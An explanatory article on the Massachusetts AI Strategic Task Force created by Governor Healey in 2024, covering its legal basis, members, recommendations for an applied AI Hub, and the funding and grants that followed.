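# The Massachusetts AI Strategic Task Force

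## How the task force was created, and who sat on it (February 2024)

Governor Maura Healey created the Massachusetts AI Strategic Task Force in February 2024 to advise her on how the state should adopt and promote artificial intelligence (AI). Its 26 members came from companies, universities, organized labor, and state and local government. They delivered their report, *Massachusetts AI Hub*, in December 2024. The report's central recommendation was a public-private body of the same name to coordinate computing power, data, research, startups and training. The task force could not make rules, award grants or spend public money.

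### Legal and budget background

Healey set up the task force through Executive Order 629. *What are Executive Orders?* (Massachusetts Trial Court Law Libraries, 2013) describes a Massachusetts executive order as a written order in which the governor sets out policies and procedures for carrying out her constitutional and statutory duties. An order can rest on the governor's general authority over the executive branch or on powers that the legislature has delegated by statute. Carlstrom (2017), writing for the State Library, traces the first formal orders to December 1941, when Governor Leverett Saltonstall organized civil defense after the attack on Pearl Harbor. Saltonstall and his two successors issued 99 orders under emergency statutes. From the 1960s, governors relied more on the clause of the state constitution that makes the governor the "supreme executive magistrate". Healey cited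 only that clause as her authority for Order 629.

The same constitution limits what such an order can do. In *Opinion of the Justices to the Governor and Council* (1947), the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court said that legislative power belongs to the General Court, the state legislature, and that the executive may never exercise it. A governor can therefore convene advisers and direct state agencies by executive order, but she cannot impose new duties on private AI developers or authorize state borrowing without a statute. The governor may accept, change or ignore an advisory body's recommendations, and those that require new law or new borrowing also need the legislature's votes.

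On the day she announced the task force, Healey also said she would ask the legislature for $100 million in capital money for an "Applied AI Hub". Capital money of this kind starts with a bond authorization, the legislature's permission to borrow up to a set sum for buildings, equipment, software and other lasting assets. The Massachusetts Taxpayers Foundation's *Capital Investment Plan Process 101* (2025) describes the steps. The governor files a bond bill, and the House and Senate must each pass it by a two-thirds vote. The administration then decides which projects to fund in an annual capital plan, which needs no vote in the legislature, and the state treasurer sells bonds to pay for them. The administration may decide to spend none of the authorized sum.

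In practice, the state spends much less than it is authorized to. State senator Will Brownsberger's *Capital spending concepts* cites official figures of $45.4 billion in authorized but unissued debt at the end of March 2024. The state had issued an average of $1.9 billion a year over the four fiscal years to June 2023, and at that pace the authorized debt would take roughly 24 years to issue. The trade newspaper Banker & Tradesman described the bond bills then before the legislature as "a menu of borrowing options", more than the state could afford.

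### The terms of Executive Order 629

*Massachusetts EO 629 (AI Strategic Task Force)* (2024), in the policy archive AGORA, reproduces the order's seven short sections. The order defines AI as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives that people give it. It defines generative AI as AI that can produce content such as text, images and multimedia. These definitions are broad enough to cover a program that scores loan applications as well as a chatbot, and they set no threshold for risk or computing power. Such breadth would matter more in a regulation, where it would decide who had to comply, than in this order, which used the definitions only to set a subject for study.

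Healey placed the task force in the Office of the Governor and put two cabinet secretaries in charge. One headed the Executive Office of Economic Development (EOED), which was then preparing a strategy to strengthen the state's main industries. The other headed the Executive Office of Technology Services and Security (EOTSS), which oversees information technology across the executive departments. Their roles suited the assignment, which was partly about growing an AI industry and partly about using AI inside government. The secretaries were to pick two advisory co-chairs from among the members.

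The Senate President and the Speaker of the House would each designate one member, and the governor would appoint at least 22 more. Her appointees had to include representatives of the City of Boston, organized labor, and the Massachusetts Technology Collaborative (MassTech), the state's quasi-public technology development agency. The rest were to be people who knew how AI is applied and had experience in fields such as technology, health care, finance or higher education. Appointees served without pay, and the governor could remove them at will. The task force had to meet at least every other month. The secretaries could form subcommittees that included outsiders, as long as a task force member chaired each one.

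The general purpose was to help make Massachusetts "a leader in AI research and development". Under that heading the order set five objectives:

1. Find opportunities to collaborate on AI in leading industries such as life sciences, health care and finance, and consider whether a "center of excellence for AI" would be feasible.
2. Recommend ways to encourage public investment in AI and to help AI startups establish themselves in the state.
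3. Recommend ways to create and keep AI-related jobs, after assessing how AI affects workers and what training they need.
4. Recommend policies, guidelines or frameworks for responsible AI, with attention to bias, equity, privacy, security and the misuse of AI-generated content.
5. Identify ways for executive agencies to do their work better with AI.

Most of the mandate concerns growth and adoption. The objective on jobs addresses workers' interests, and public protection falls mainly under the one on responsible AI, which does not mention catastrophic risks from the most capable models. The administration described the mandate even more narrowly in public. *Governor Healey Signs Executive Order Establishing Artificial Intelligence (AI) Strategic Task Force* (2024), from the Massachusetts Governor's Office, gave the mission as recommending how to support businesses in adopting AI and help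 startups grow. The administration also seems to have chosen some of its plans before consulting the task force. Healey was already seeking money for an AI hub when she asked the task force to consider a center of excellence, and Northeastern University students were already building AI tools for state agencies under a program called InnovateMA.

The task force had to give the governor a written report summarizing its work and the input it had received, with recommendations on each of the five objectives. The order set no deadline for the report and did not require anyone to publish it or send it to the legislature. Senator Bruce Tarr, the Republican minority leader, proposed different terms in an amendment that the Massachusetts Legislature lists as *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Task Force*. It would have amended the Senate's version of the FutureTech Act, a $1.24 billion bond authorization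 for state technology that the Senate passed in June 2024, according to *Senate Acts to Invest in Cybersecurity, Online Accessibility, New Technology* (2024), from Senator Michael Moore's office. Tarr's amendment would have established the task force in statute, given the minority leaders of both chambers a designee each, and added an objective on standards for the state's own use of AI. It would also have required a report to both the governor and the legislature by December 31, 2024.

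Healey's order took effect immediately and was to remain in force until 30 days after the task force delivered its report. The task force did so in December 2024, so the order expired between December 31, 2024 and January 30, 2025. Nothing in the order would keep the task force going after that, so on a plain reading it no longer exists, and only a new order or a statute could revive it. The AI Hub is a separate institution. The task force's priorities still have some legal force because the Mass Leads Act, an economic development law, requires certain state AI grants to be consistent with them. That law, the Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act Relative to Strengthening Massachusetts' Economic Leadership*, makes the grant money available until June 30, 2029.

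### Two orders in two days

Official documents give different dates for the task force's creation. In a press release dated February 14, 2024, the Governor's Office announced that Healey had signed the order that day. Drysdale (2024), in *Massachusetts to create AI task force to support adoption of technology*, also reported that she signed it that Wednesday. Order 629, however, is dated February 15, and its first section immediately rescinds an Executive Order 628. An index of governors' orders from the Massachusetts Trial Court Law Libraries (2022), last updated in March 2024, lists both numbers under the same title, "Establishing an Artificial Intelligence Strategic Task Force". Healey most likely signed Order 628 on February 14 and replaced it with Order 629 a day later. The task force's own report gives February 14 as the signing date of Order 629, a date that may have come from the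 press release.

The membership changed at about the same time. The list that Axios published on February 14, in *Massachusetts taps tech leaders, Boston officials for AI task force*, had 25 names and no labor representative. The next day Senator Michael Moore's office also put the total at 25, in *Governor Healey Names Senator Michael Moore, 24 others to Artificial Intelligence Strategic Task Force* (2024). Drysdale gave the same total, as did Worcester Polytechnic Institute (WPI) when it announced its president's appointment. The Governor's Office then amended its press release "to reflect an additional member" and raised the total to 26. The only new name was Chrissy Lynch of the AFL-CIO, the union federation. She must have joined by February 17, when the local news site New Bedford Guide reprinted the 26-name version, with a link to Order 629, in *Massachusetts Gov. Healey signs executive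 order establishing A.I. strategic task force* (2024).

Healey may have reissued the order to bring in organized labor. Order 629 mentions organized labor twice, once among the groups that the membership must represent and once as a required seat. The size of the task force is also consistent with this. Two secretaries, two legislative designees and at least 22 appointees make a minimum of 26 members, one more than the original 25. And if Order 628 had left room for a labor member, Healey could have appointed one without a new order.

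Still, neither Order 629 nor the amended press release explains the reissue, and the wording of Order 628 is not available for comparison, so the reason may have been an unrelated drafting error. If labor was the reason, the administration did little to publicize it, since even the amended release describes the members as coming from business, higher education and government.

The Mass Leads Act ties its AI grants to the task force "established by Executive Order No. 628", an order that was rescinded soon after it was issued. Senator Michael Moore, a member of the task force, tried to correct the number in July 2024, while the bill was before the Senate. The Massachusetts Legislature's records list his one-line amendment as *Artificial Intelligence Task Force Executive Order Correction*, but the bill-tracking site FastDemocracy shows it as withdrawn, and the wrong number stayed in the law.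 The mistake probably has no practical effect, since the act also gives the task force's full name.

### The members

The table below groups the 26 people on the official list by their main affiliation. A few could fit in more than one row. Patricia Geli, for example, appears on the list under both C10 Labs and MIT.

| Sector | Members | Number |
|---|---|---|
| State executive branch and MassTech | Yvonne Hao (EOED, co-chair), Jason Snyder (EOTSS, co-chair), Patrick Larkin (MassTech) | 3 |
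| State legislature | Representative Tricia Farley-Bouvier, Senator Michael Moore | 2 |
| City of Boston | Santiago Garces (co-chair), Segun Idowu | 2 |
| Universities and research institutes | Mike Milligan (University of Massachusetts, co-chair), Erica Bradshaw (Harvard), Usama Fayyad (Northeastern), Robert Johnson (Western New England University), Grace Wang (WPI), Jeremy Wertheimer (Broad Institute) | 6 |
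| Large technology companies | Spyros Matsoukas (Amazon), Fernanda Viegas (Google), Soundar Srinivasan (Microsoft) | 3 |
| Startups and investors | Patricia Geli (C10 Labs/MIT), Meghan Joyce (Duckbill), Armen Mkrtchyan (Flagship Pioneering), Rudina Seseri (Glasswing) | 4 |
| Health care and life sciences | Jeffrey Leiden (Vertex Pharmaceuticals), Jane Moran (Mass General Brigham), Ed Park (Devoted Health) | 3 |
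| Finance and insurance | Vipin Mayar (Fidelity), Sears Merritt (MassMutual) | 2 |
| Organized labor | Chrissy Lynch (AFL-CIO) | 1 |

Companies, investors and one hospital system held 12 of the 26 seats, government and MassTech seven, universities and research institutes six, and labor one. Three of the four co-chairs were chief information officers: Snyder for the state, Milligan for the University of Massachusetts and Garces for Boston. The fourth, Hao, ran economic development. The co-chairs therefore knew a good deal about buying and running technology in large public institutions and attracting industry.

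Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell AI products and cloud computing, so they would benefit from wider adoption and had an interest in any rules that followed. Their employees also brought technical knowledge that state officials would have struggled to find elsewhere. In a statement accompanying the press release, Matsoukas said Amazon wanted an "innovation-friendly and coordinated approach" to responsible AI policy. Moore and Farley-Bouvier were the only members who could vote on state law, and both later took part in the legislature's work on AI.

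Lynch was the only member who represented a workers' organization. She had become president of the Massachusetts AFL-CIO in October 2023. She later co-chaired an AI task force of the national AFL-CIO's state branches, and in an AFL-CIO press release she called on states to "draw the line between tech innovation and tech domination".

No one on the list represented a consumer, civil-liberties, privacy or AI safety organization. Patients, schoolteachers and municipalities other than Boston also had no representative. Individual members may well have cared about these matters, and Viegas co-led a Google research group on how people and AI interact. The order asked for recommendations on bias, privacy and misuse, but it did not require the governor to appoint anyone from an organization whose main work is to protect the public from those harms. Apart from the legislative designees, it reserved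 seats only for Boston, MassTech and organized labor.

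## What the task force did and recommended (February to December 2024)

### The working groups

The task force worked for about nine months, in three phases. In the first, its members led nine working groups, each on one sector of the economy, and brought in industry leaders to join them. The Massachusetts Governor's Office had said in February that the groups would cover sectors such as education, health care, life sciences, robotics and financial services. Each group gave the task force recommendations for its sector. In the second phase, six new groups studied needs that had come up in many sectors, looking at them across the whole economy. The third phase was drafting.

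According to the Commonwealth of Massachusetts report, nearly 250 people took part in these 15 groups, which held about 30 meetings in all. The groups averaged about two meetings each, which is enough to gather proposals but not to examine them closely, unless they did much of their work between meetings.

Universities whose staff took part have identified three of the groups. Suffolk University's *Suffolk Deans Provide Support to State's New AI Task Force* (2024) names one on "talent, training, and workers" and one on legal and regulatory matters, which the dean of Suffolk's law school joined. Barlow (2024), in *BU to Help Massachusetts Expand Access to Artificial Intelligence Computing*, describes a third, on "moonshot projects" that would need state money and many partners. Azer Bestavros, an associate provost at Boston University who served on the third group, told Barlow that he always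 cited the Massachusetts Green High Performance Computing Center (MGHPCC), a shared academic computing site in Holyoke, as an example of what state investment could achieve. He thought the argument "carried a lot of weight", and the recommendations did give the center a leading part. Boston University stood to gain from them because it is one of the center's partners.

Healey's order required the task force to summarize the input it received. The report has an appendix on the process but does not reproduce the nine sets of sector recommendations, so a reader cannot tell which proposals came from hospitals and which from banks. Some of the ideas in circulation were more specific than anything in the final report. Axios' *Healey admin's AI blueprint for Massachusetts starts to take shape* describes a task force event at which Northeastern researchers showed Healey a robot that sorts scallops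 with metal chopsticks, meant to ease a shortage of workers in the fishing industry.

In one sentence, the task force acknowledged that it "did not reach unanimous agreement" but called the recommendations a "shared vision." It recorded no votes or dissents and did not identify the disputed points, and no member appears to have described the disagreements publicly since.

Two members' later positions give at most a hint of what they said on the task force. In February 2024 Representative Tricia Farley-Bouvier welcomed Healey's approach, telling New Hampshire Public Radio (*Pittsfield state representative to serve on statewide AI task force*, 2024) that many other states were "only doing the defense around AI". By August 2025, in remarks published by the Massachusetts High Technology Council (2025), a business association, she was complaining that industry was "digging in on offense" while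 only some legislators spoke up for protections. The Massachusetts AFL-CIO, whose president, Chrissy Lynch, held the labor seat, campaigned in 2025 for limits on automated decisions at work. Each may have raised such concerns in 2024 or come to them later.

### The AI Hub and its principles

The task force built its recommendations around the proposed AI Hub. It wanted Massachusetts to lead the world in "applied AI", which in practice meant using AI in industries where the state was already strong, such as life sciences, health care, robotics, climate technology and finance. It showed less interest in building the most capable general models, though it hoped that "some frontier companies" would base development teams in the state.

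The Hub would have three components: equity and values, infrastructure, and what the task force called the innovation and talent ecosystem. Under the first, the task force set out four principles:

- Responsible and ethical AI, which covers transparency, fairness, accountability and respect for individual rights.
- Inclusivity and equity, so that rural areas benefit as well as cities and underrepresented groups share in developing AI and making decisions about it.
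- Collaboration and partnership among universities, companies, government and nonprofits.
- Environmental sustainability, through energy-efficient computing, renewable power and consistency with the state's climate goals.

The task force gave figures only for the last of these principles. It cited an estimate that AI servers could use up to 134 terawatt-hours of electricity by 2027, roughly Argentina's annual use. It also cited a Goldman Sachs projection that power demand from AI-related data centers would grow by 160 percent between 2023 and 2030. Neither figure is specific to Massachusetts, and the task force set no energy limit for the Hub. The other principles are just as vague. The Hub was supposed to set a national standard for responsible AI, but the task force did not describe what the standard would contain or when a project would fail it.

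### Data and computing

The most detailed proposal is the Massachusetts Data Commons, a shared system through which researchers, companies and policymakers could find and use datasets. The task force called the supply of good data "the core limiting factor" in AI development, without citing evidence. *The High Tech Agenda* (2024), a Massachusetts High Technology Council newsletter, provides some evidence for health care. Summarizing a white paper the council wrote with Boston Consulting Group, it estimates that about 97 percent of health data goes unused and that AI projects typically spend about 80 percent of their time handling data. It attributes these problems to privacy and security concerns, systems that cannot exchange data, and unclear technical standards, all of which the Data Commons would address.

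The Commons would prepare and check data centrally, so that each user did not have to repeat the work, and would offer it through common software interfaces. Data owners could set conditions on who used their data and for what, and the Hub would enforce those conditions. A consent system would track what the people described in the data had agreed to. Separate rules would settle ownership and intellectual property, and incentives would encourage organizations to share data. The task force wanted to start with pilot projects and expand in phases.

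It named two techniques for protecting privacy. Differential privacy adds a controlled amount of random noise to results computed from a dataset. Under the standard definition, if two versions of the dataset differ only in one person's record, the probability of any set of possible results under one version is at most e^ε times its probability under the other. When ε is small, a published result reveals very little about whether a given person is in the data, but the extra noise makes the result less accurate. Confidential computing protects data during processing by running the computation in an isolated area of the hardware, so that even the machine's operator cannot read the data. A hospital could let a startup train a diagnostic model on its scans without handing over copies. The finished model could still reveal something about a patient, so a careful system might use both techniques.

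The task force did not choose a value for ε, say whether patients would have to opt in, or propose penalties for misuse. It argued that organizations that now refuse to share data would come to trust a public-private body. That may be right, but the Hub would both solicit data and police its use, and the task force proposed no outside supervisor.

The task force wanted to build on existing computing resources. The Hub would network machines at universities, research institutes and companies, and manage access to them through a central system. It would rely mainly on the MGHPCC and the Massachusetts Open Cloud, a public computing cloud that a consortium of public and private institutions has supported since 2013. In the short term, the Hub would make deals with commercial cloud providers to cover unmet demand. It would add its own capacity as money allowed, with public institutions, universities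 and companies investing jointly.

The MGHPCC was a reasonable model for this. Barlow reports that universities, businesses and taxpayers put $95 million into opening it, and that its partners are Boston University, Harvard, MIT, Northeastern, the University of Massachusetts and Yale. But serving a center's founding universities is easier than serving startups and small companies as well. The task force promised "equitable access" but did not explain who would get priority when demand exceeded supply, or estimate how many processors the state needed.

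### Research, companies and workers

The task force proposed grants for research projects that cross disciplines or join universities with companies, including projects to develop AI models or adapt existing ones to particular industries. It cited active AI-related awards from the National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal research funder, which totaled more than $182 million across 41 Massachusetts institutions in November 2024. MIT held $54.2 million, Harvard $35.5 million and Northeastern $31.7 million, together about two-thirds of the total. This supports the task force's point that smaller institutions have fewer resources, but the count is rough because it relies on a keyword search for "artificial intelligence" and leaves out other federal funders.

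For startups, the task force proposed a Massachusetts AI Innovation Fund, which would make early-stage grants to companies in the state's main industries and might work with venture capital firms on later funding. It also suggested an "AI Founder in Residence" program at major research institutions, grants to organizations that mentor entrepreneurs, and the use of existing tax incentives to keep startups in the state.

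The task force proposed an "AI adoption pathway" for small and medium-sized firms. It would begin with workshops and case studies, then offer consulting, along with grants or subsidies for hardware and software. The state could also pay for pilot projects to show other firms what worked. The task force saw an opportunity here to ask workers how employers should apply AI, but it did not propose giving workers a formal say.

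The task force recommended training workers through apprenticeships, on-the-job learning and short credentials, with priority for people whose jobs AI affects and for underrepresented groups. The Hub could work with labor organizations on this. For schools, the task force wanted age-appropriate lessons in AI and data literacy, teacher training, and hackathons.

### The evidence on talent

The task force's main argument about talent was that Massachusetts trains AI specialists and then loses most of them. In 2022 the state produced more than 6,500 graduates in AI-related fields, the most per resident of any state. About 40 percent of them, or roughly 2,600, stayed, compared with about 80 percent in California, New York and Texas. At that higher rate, Massachusetts would have kept about 5,200. The difference of 2,600 people a year is about a tenth of the 25,700 workers in the state who, by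 the task force's count, had AI-related roles or skills.

The retention rates come from the High Technology Council's white paper with Boston Consulting Group. In its newsletter, the council gives the rate as about 38 percent for Massachusetts and more than 80 percent for the other states. The council has an interest in showing that people are leaving, since in the same newsletter it blames the state's tax on millionaires for driving out high earners and businesses. It was also close to the task force members it informed. Its *MassVision2050 Analysis* lists a president named Grace Wang on the project's advisory board, and she is very probably the WPI president who sat on the task force. Yvonne Hao, the economic development secretary and task force co-chair, stressed in June 2024 how well the administration's economic plan matched the council's program.

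Massachusetts High Technology Council's *Artificial Intelligence MHTC Factpack 2025* (2026) again puts retention at about 40 percent, and the points above don't make the figures wrong. But the comparison between states may mislead, because Massachusetts universities draw many students from other states and countries, and some of them would go home whatever the state did. Comparing students by where they grew up would better show how much policy could change retention. The task force did not estimate how many graduates its own proposals would keep.

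The council also prepared other figures with the consulting firm McKinsey. Massachusetts ranked fifth among the states in AI job postings and had 6 percent of the country's AI professionals, compared with 2.6 percent of its workforce. The task force offered only "anecdotal evidence" of a shortage of people who know both AI and a particular industry, though the council's newsletter reported that fewer than 5 percent of the state's AI graduates went into health care and life sciences. All these figures describe 2024 or earlier.

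### Rival states and countries

The task force argued that Massachusetts had to act fast because others already had. It counted about 60 countries with national AI strategies and more than 30 states that had taken some action on AI. Its survey covers nine foreign competitors, including the European Union, and four states. These are some of the commitments it listed:

| Place | Commitment |
|---|---|
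| New York | $400 million for the Empire AI computing center, $275 million of it from the state |
| New Jersey | An AI hub with Princeton University, which bought 300 advanced processors for $10 million, and tax incentives for AI businesses |
| Canada | A package of $2.4 billion (Canadian), about $2 billion of it for computing |
| France | A national plan that emphasizes computing, alongside €4 billion promised by Microsoft |
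| Saudi Arabia | A planned AI investment fund of $40 billion |

The task force concluded that Massachusetts should launch its own hub quickly "or risk being left behind by peers". The survey shows that competitors were spending money, but it is much weaker evidence that hubs work, since most of the programs were about a year old or less and the task force reported few results from them. The task force conceded that there was "no defined playbook for AI yet".

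The survey also leaves out some unflattering local evidence. The task force cited an April 2024 Axios article to show Seattle's strength in AI hiring. Axios' *Boston outpaced by other AI hotspots, analysis finds* (2024), published four days earlier and apparently based on the same analysis, gives the Boston area 17.8 new AI job postings per 100,000 residents in the first quarter of that year. That was above the national figure of 11.7 but far below Seattle's 74.4 and San Jose's 142.4. The gap strengthens the case for doing something, but it fits poorly with the task force's claim that the state had "all the ingredients to lead".

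### Comparison with the order's five objectives

The task force addressed all five of the order's objectives, but very unevenly.

| Objective | Main proposals | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| Collaboration and a center of excellence | AI Hub, Data Commons, shared computing, research grants | Staffing and any study of feasibility |
| Public investment and startups | AI Innovation Fund, founder programs, tax incentives | Size of the fund and who would qualify |
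| Jobs and training | Apprenticeships, short credentials, AI literacy in schools | Any estimate of jobs gained or lost |
| Responsible AI | Four principles, rules for shared data | Draft laws or regulations |
| AI in state agencies | Wider adoption, purchasing standards | Which agencies and which uses |

The first two objectives produced named programs that the state could fund. The job training proposals are fairly concrete, but the task force did not provide the assessment Healey had requested of how AI would affect workers. Estimates of that effect differ a good deal. In its white paper, the council expected AI to assist with most tasks in health care and life sciences rather than replace workers. A later analysis by Digital Planet, a research program at Tufts University, put more than 260,000 jobs in the state at risk (*AI threatens 260K Massachusetts jobs, study finds, sparking calls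 for retraining*). If that estimate is right, a training program designed around the council's forecast might be far too small.

The task force called for "ongoing dialogue" with state and federal lawmakers so that laws would protect residents while leaving room for innovation and growth. One of its working groups dealt with legal and regulatory questions, but the task force drafted no rules and did not say where existing law fell short. Healey had listed the misuse of AI-generated content by name, but the task force addressed it only by noting that some other states regulate deepfakes. The recommendation closest to binding protection was the plan for governing the Data Commons, which would cover only the data shared through it.

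The advice on state agencies was also general. The task force endorsed the state's existing purchasing standards for AI vendors and encouraged agencies to adopt more AI. It could have drawn on the state's own trials with Northeastern students. Axios reports that students working on the state's paratransit service dropped a higher-tech idea after learning that most riders preferred to phone, and set out to improve the phone process instead. The Massachusetts Executive Office of Technology Services and Security's *Artificial Intelligence at the Commonwealth* treats AI inside government as largely separate from the task force's work. The December 2024 report recommends no vendor or product, although an online campaign letter, Action Network's *Tell Gov. Healey*, claims that Healey acted on the task force's recommendation when she later contracted with OpenAI to supply ChatGPT to state employees.

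### Costs and catastrophic risks

The task force did not estimate the cost of any recommendation. It pointed to money the legislature had recently authorized and asked the Hub to adopt performance indicators, but it proposed no budget, timetable or targets. It had enough information for at least a rough estimate. Princeton paid about $33,000 per processor, so 1,000 processors at that price would have cost about $33 million before buildings, power and staff. Without cost estimates, Healey and the legislature could not use the report to judge whether a dollar would do more good in computing, startup grants or worker training.

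The task force also did not discuss catastrophic risks from advanced AI, such as help with making biological weapons or the loss of human control over a powerful system. The closest it came was a paragraph on cybersecurity, which concerns attacks on AI systems and their data. Healey had not asked about catastrophic risks, and they are more relevant to the frontier companies that the task force hoped to attract than to helping a small manufacturer adopt AI. Other governments were already considering these risks. In its survey, the task force listed Britain's £100 million Foundation Model Taskforce as an example of public investment in AI. In November 2023, the British government had turned that body into the AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities.

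## From a funding request to a working AI Hub (2024 to 2026)

### The order of events

Healey announced her $100 million request for an "Applied AI Hub" in February 2024, ten months before the task force recommended one. Graham, writing for the innovation policy group SSTI, reports that both chambers of the legislature approved a compromise version of the Mass Leads Act on November 14, 2024. Healey signed it on November 20, according to the consultancy DMA. The task force did not report until December. Healey announced the launch of the Hub that month, as Hill (2024) describes in *Massachusetts AI Hub Coming to the MGHPCC*.

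By the time the task force reported, the project already had a name, an authorized sum, an administrator (MassTech) and a list of industries. In February the Massachusetts Governor's Office had named life sciences, health care, financial services, advanced manufacturing, robotics and education, and the act contains almost the same list. Advising against a hub would have contradicted a law the governor had signed a few weeks earlier.

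However, Healey's order asked the members to consider whether an AI center of excellence was feasible, and her funding request needed the legislature's approval. The "hub" of February 2024 was also much less developed than the one in the report. The Governor's Office described a capital grant program that would let the state act on the task force's priorities, and did not mention a data-sharing system or a permanent staff. The members therefore had real influence over what the Hub would do, although the decision to have one seems to have been largely settled.

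The task force had no power to oversee where the $100 million went, and it disbanded before MassTech awarded any of the grants described below. NBC Boston's *Inside Massachusetts' push to lean into applied AI* incorrectly said that it would oversee the spending.

### The $100 million request

The House approved the $100 million that Healey wanted, and the Senate approved $103 million. The final act kept the Senate's figure, according to the Massachusetts Legislature's comparison of the two versions. At least $3 million of it must go to a Worcester research center for AI in financial services, which would also run education programs and support entrepreneurs.

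The act limits the grants to capital expenses, which suits processors and laboratory equipment much better than teachers' salaries or advice for small businesses. This limit may partly explain why the Hub's computing project is much larger than anything else it has announced.

The administration has planned to use only part of the authorization so far. Martin's *Team Massachusetts*, a budget brief from the state's finance office, puts the Hub's share of the capital plan at $68.6 million over fiscal years 2026 to 2030, about two-thirds of the sum authorized. Fiscal 2030 begins on July 1, 2029, the day after the authorization expires, so money planned for that year would probably need an extension or a new authorization. The next year's plan, shown in the Commonwealth of Massachusetts' *Applied AI Hub*, allots $33,338,995 for fiscal 2027 alone, nearly half of the earlier five-year total. The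 administration has either sped up the program or moved unspent money forward.

MassTech and the administration have announced two large commitments through the Hub: $31 million for computing in Holyoke and about $2.9 million in research grants. Together they come to about a third of the authorization, if all the money came from it. It is unclear how much the recipients have received and spent.

### The $25 million for state agencies

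Healey requested the second sum separately, in the FutureTech Act, which she filed in January 2024, before she created the task force. The bill sought $25 million for AI projects inside state government. The Healey-Driscoll Administration's brief on the bill, *The FutureTech Act of 2024*, names the projects behind most of the larger requests, such as $120 million to replace the state's payroll and financial systems. For AI, it refers only to "future AI projects" that match the administration's priorities.

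The legislature passed the act on July 24, 2024, according to Senate President Karen Spilka's release *Massachusetts Legislature Passes the FutureTech Act* (2024). The act authorized the full $25 million, about 2 percent of its $1.26 billion in borrowing. The final text, the Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act to provide for the future information technology needs of Massachusetts* (2024), lets agencies use the money to plan, buy, license and install AI systems through the end of 2030, provided they follow the state's security policies. Separately, the act sets aside at least $150,000 for the city of Worcester to bring AI into its business processes.

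The $25 million comes with a stricter reporting rule than the larger sum. By November 1 of each year through 2030, the secretary of administration and finance must send the state auditor and four legislative committees a complete accounting of the AI projects and spending. These reports should show how much of the money agencies have used. The technology office's public page on AI lists only the authorized amount.

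| Stage | Applied AI Hub | AI in state agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Requested | $100 million | $25 million |
| Authorized | $103 million, until June 30, 2029 | $25 million, until December 31, 2030 |
| Planned | $68.6 million over fiscal 2026–2030; a later plan has $33.3 million for fiscal 2027 | Unclear |
| Committed in announced grants | About $33.9 million | Unclear |
| Spent | Unclear | Unclear |

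### The Hub's staff, partners and grants

The Hub is a division of MassTech, according to the Massachusetts AI Hub's *Solicitation No. 2026-JAII-05*. The administration hired Sabrina Mansur as the Hub's director in 2025. The Hub's main partners are the MGHPCC and the center's six universities. In May 2026 it added IBM and the software company Red Hat as partners, and it designed The Open Accelerator, a program for startups, with them. The Executive Office of Economic Development's *Healey-Driscoll Administration Joins with IBM, Red Hat to Launch AI Accelerator* (2026) announced that applications were open for the first group of startups.

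The Hub's main grant program is the AI Models Innovation Challenge, which began in February 2025. It pays for models built for a single task, on the reasoning that these use less energy and are easier to commercialize than general systems. The Hub announced the first awards in October 2025. MassTech chose seven of 61 submissions from universities and nonprofits and awarded them $2,882,219 in total. Industry and academic partners added more than $950,000.

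| Recipient | Project | Award |
|---|---|---|
| EarthDNA | Reuse, resale and recycling of footwear | $1,000,000 |
| Northeastern University | Risk assessments for coastal communities | $504,043 |
| Western New England University | Detecting defects in 3D-printed metal | $500,000 |
| WPI | Turning mixed waste into fuel | $381,931 |
| WPI | Training data for recycling robots | $279,731 |
| Boston Children's Hospital | Care for children with Crohn's disease | $200,014 |
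| Northeastern University | Early-stage product design | $16,500 |

Five of the seven awards, and 58 percent of the money, went to three universities that had a president or professor on the task force. This is weak evidence of favoritism, because MassTech ran a competition and the state's research universities would be likely winners under almost any process. Still, some institutions that helped set the priorities later benefited from them.

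The projects' benefits are still forecasts. EarthDNA, for example, aims to cut footwear waste in the state by 30 percent and create more than 200 jobs by 2030, which are ambitious targets for a $1 million grant.

### The computing system in Holyoke

The Hub's largest project is a shared computing system at the MGHPCC called the Artificial Intelligence Compute Resources (AICR). Healey announced a $31 million state grant for it in May 2025. BusinessWest reported that the center's call for proposals covered the first of three planned stages. According to MassTech, the Boston-area integrator Cambridge Computer won the job in December 2025, with equipment from Dell Technologies and the data storage company VAST Data. The MGHPCC oversees construction and installation.

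The plan is for "hundreds" of Nvidia B200 and RTX graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that perform many calculations at once and handle most of the computation in training and running AI models. MassTech did not give an exact number. Princeton paid $33,000 per processor for New Jersey's hub. At that price, $31 million would buy about 940 if spent on nothing else, so "hundreds" is plausible. Holyoke's municipal hydroelectric plant is to supply the power.

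The center's six universities are to match the state's initial investment, which would bring the total to about $62 million. MassTech expects total funding to exceed $120 million by 2030 but did not say who would supply the other $58 million or so. MassTech also called AICR one of the largest systems to come out of any state's AI initiative, but even at $120 million, the project would cost less than a third as much as New York's $400 million Empire AI.

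The Massachusetts AI Hub's *Artificial Intelligence Compute Resources* partly answers the question of who gets priority, which the task force had left open. At least 40 percent of computing time will go to startups, entrepreneurs and partner institutions, including nonprofits and colleges outside the consortium. The six member universities could therefore use up to 60 percent, roughly in line with their half of the initial cost. The Hub has not explained how it will divide the 40 percent. A startup could have to compete with every community college in the state, and a first-come, first-served rule would favor whichever had staff ready to use the machines.

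It is unclear whether the system is running. MassTech described it in the future tense in December 2025, and prospective users can register their interest on the Hub's website. Neither MassTech nor the Hub appears to have announced an opening since.

### Progress on the other recommendations

The **Data Commons** is at an early stage. MassTech sought consultants for a "Data Commons Collaborative", with bids due in October 2025, according to a copy of its procurement list on the grants website Granted AI. In its 2026 grant notice, the Hub says it expects recipients to contribute to the same project. The Hub does not seem to have published a catalogue of datasets, or the consent and ownership rules that the task force wanted.

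Startups have the accelerator and the promised computing time, but there is no public sign of the proposed AI Innovation Fund for companies. Applicants for the first round of model grants came from universities and nonprofits. The act allows spending on the "incubation" of AI firms, so the lack of a fund probably reflects priorities, though the restriction to capital expenses would make a fund harder to run.

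The Hub's website lists two training programs, Future Ready and a Summer Career Academy in AI, and the state technology office lists an AI curriculum for schools. The task force's other ideas included a founder-in-residence program and an adoption pathway for small businesses. The website lists neither, though the Hub may be doing similar work under another name.

The state has made more visible progress on the recommendations about its own agencies. The Executive Office of Technology Services and Security's *Commonwealth AI Center of Excellence* describes an internal center that reviews the risks of proposed AI projects, trains employees and publishes guidelines for AI contracts. This center is separate from the industry-facing center of excellence that Healey asked the task force to consider. The office dates the program from April 2024, so it also began before the task force reported.

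### AI inside state government

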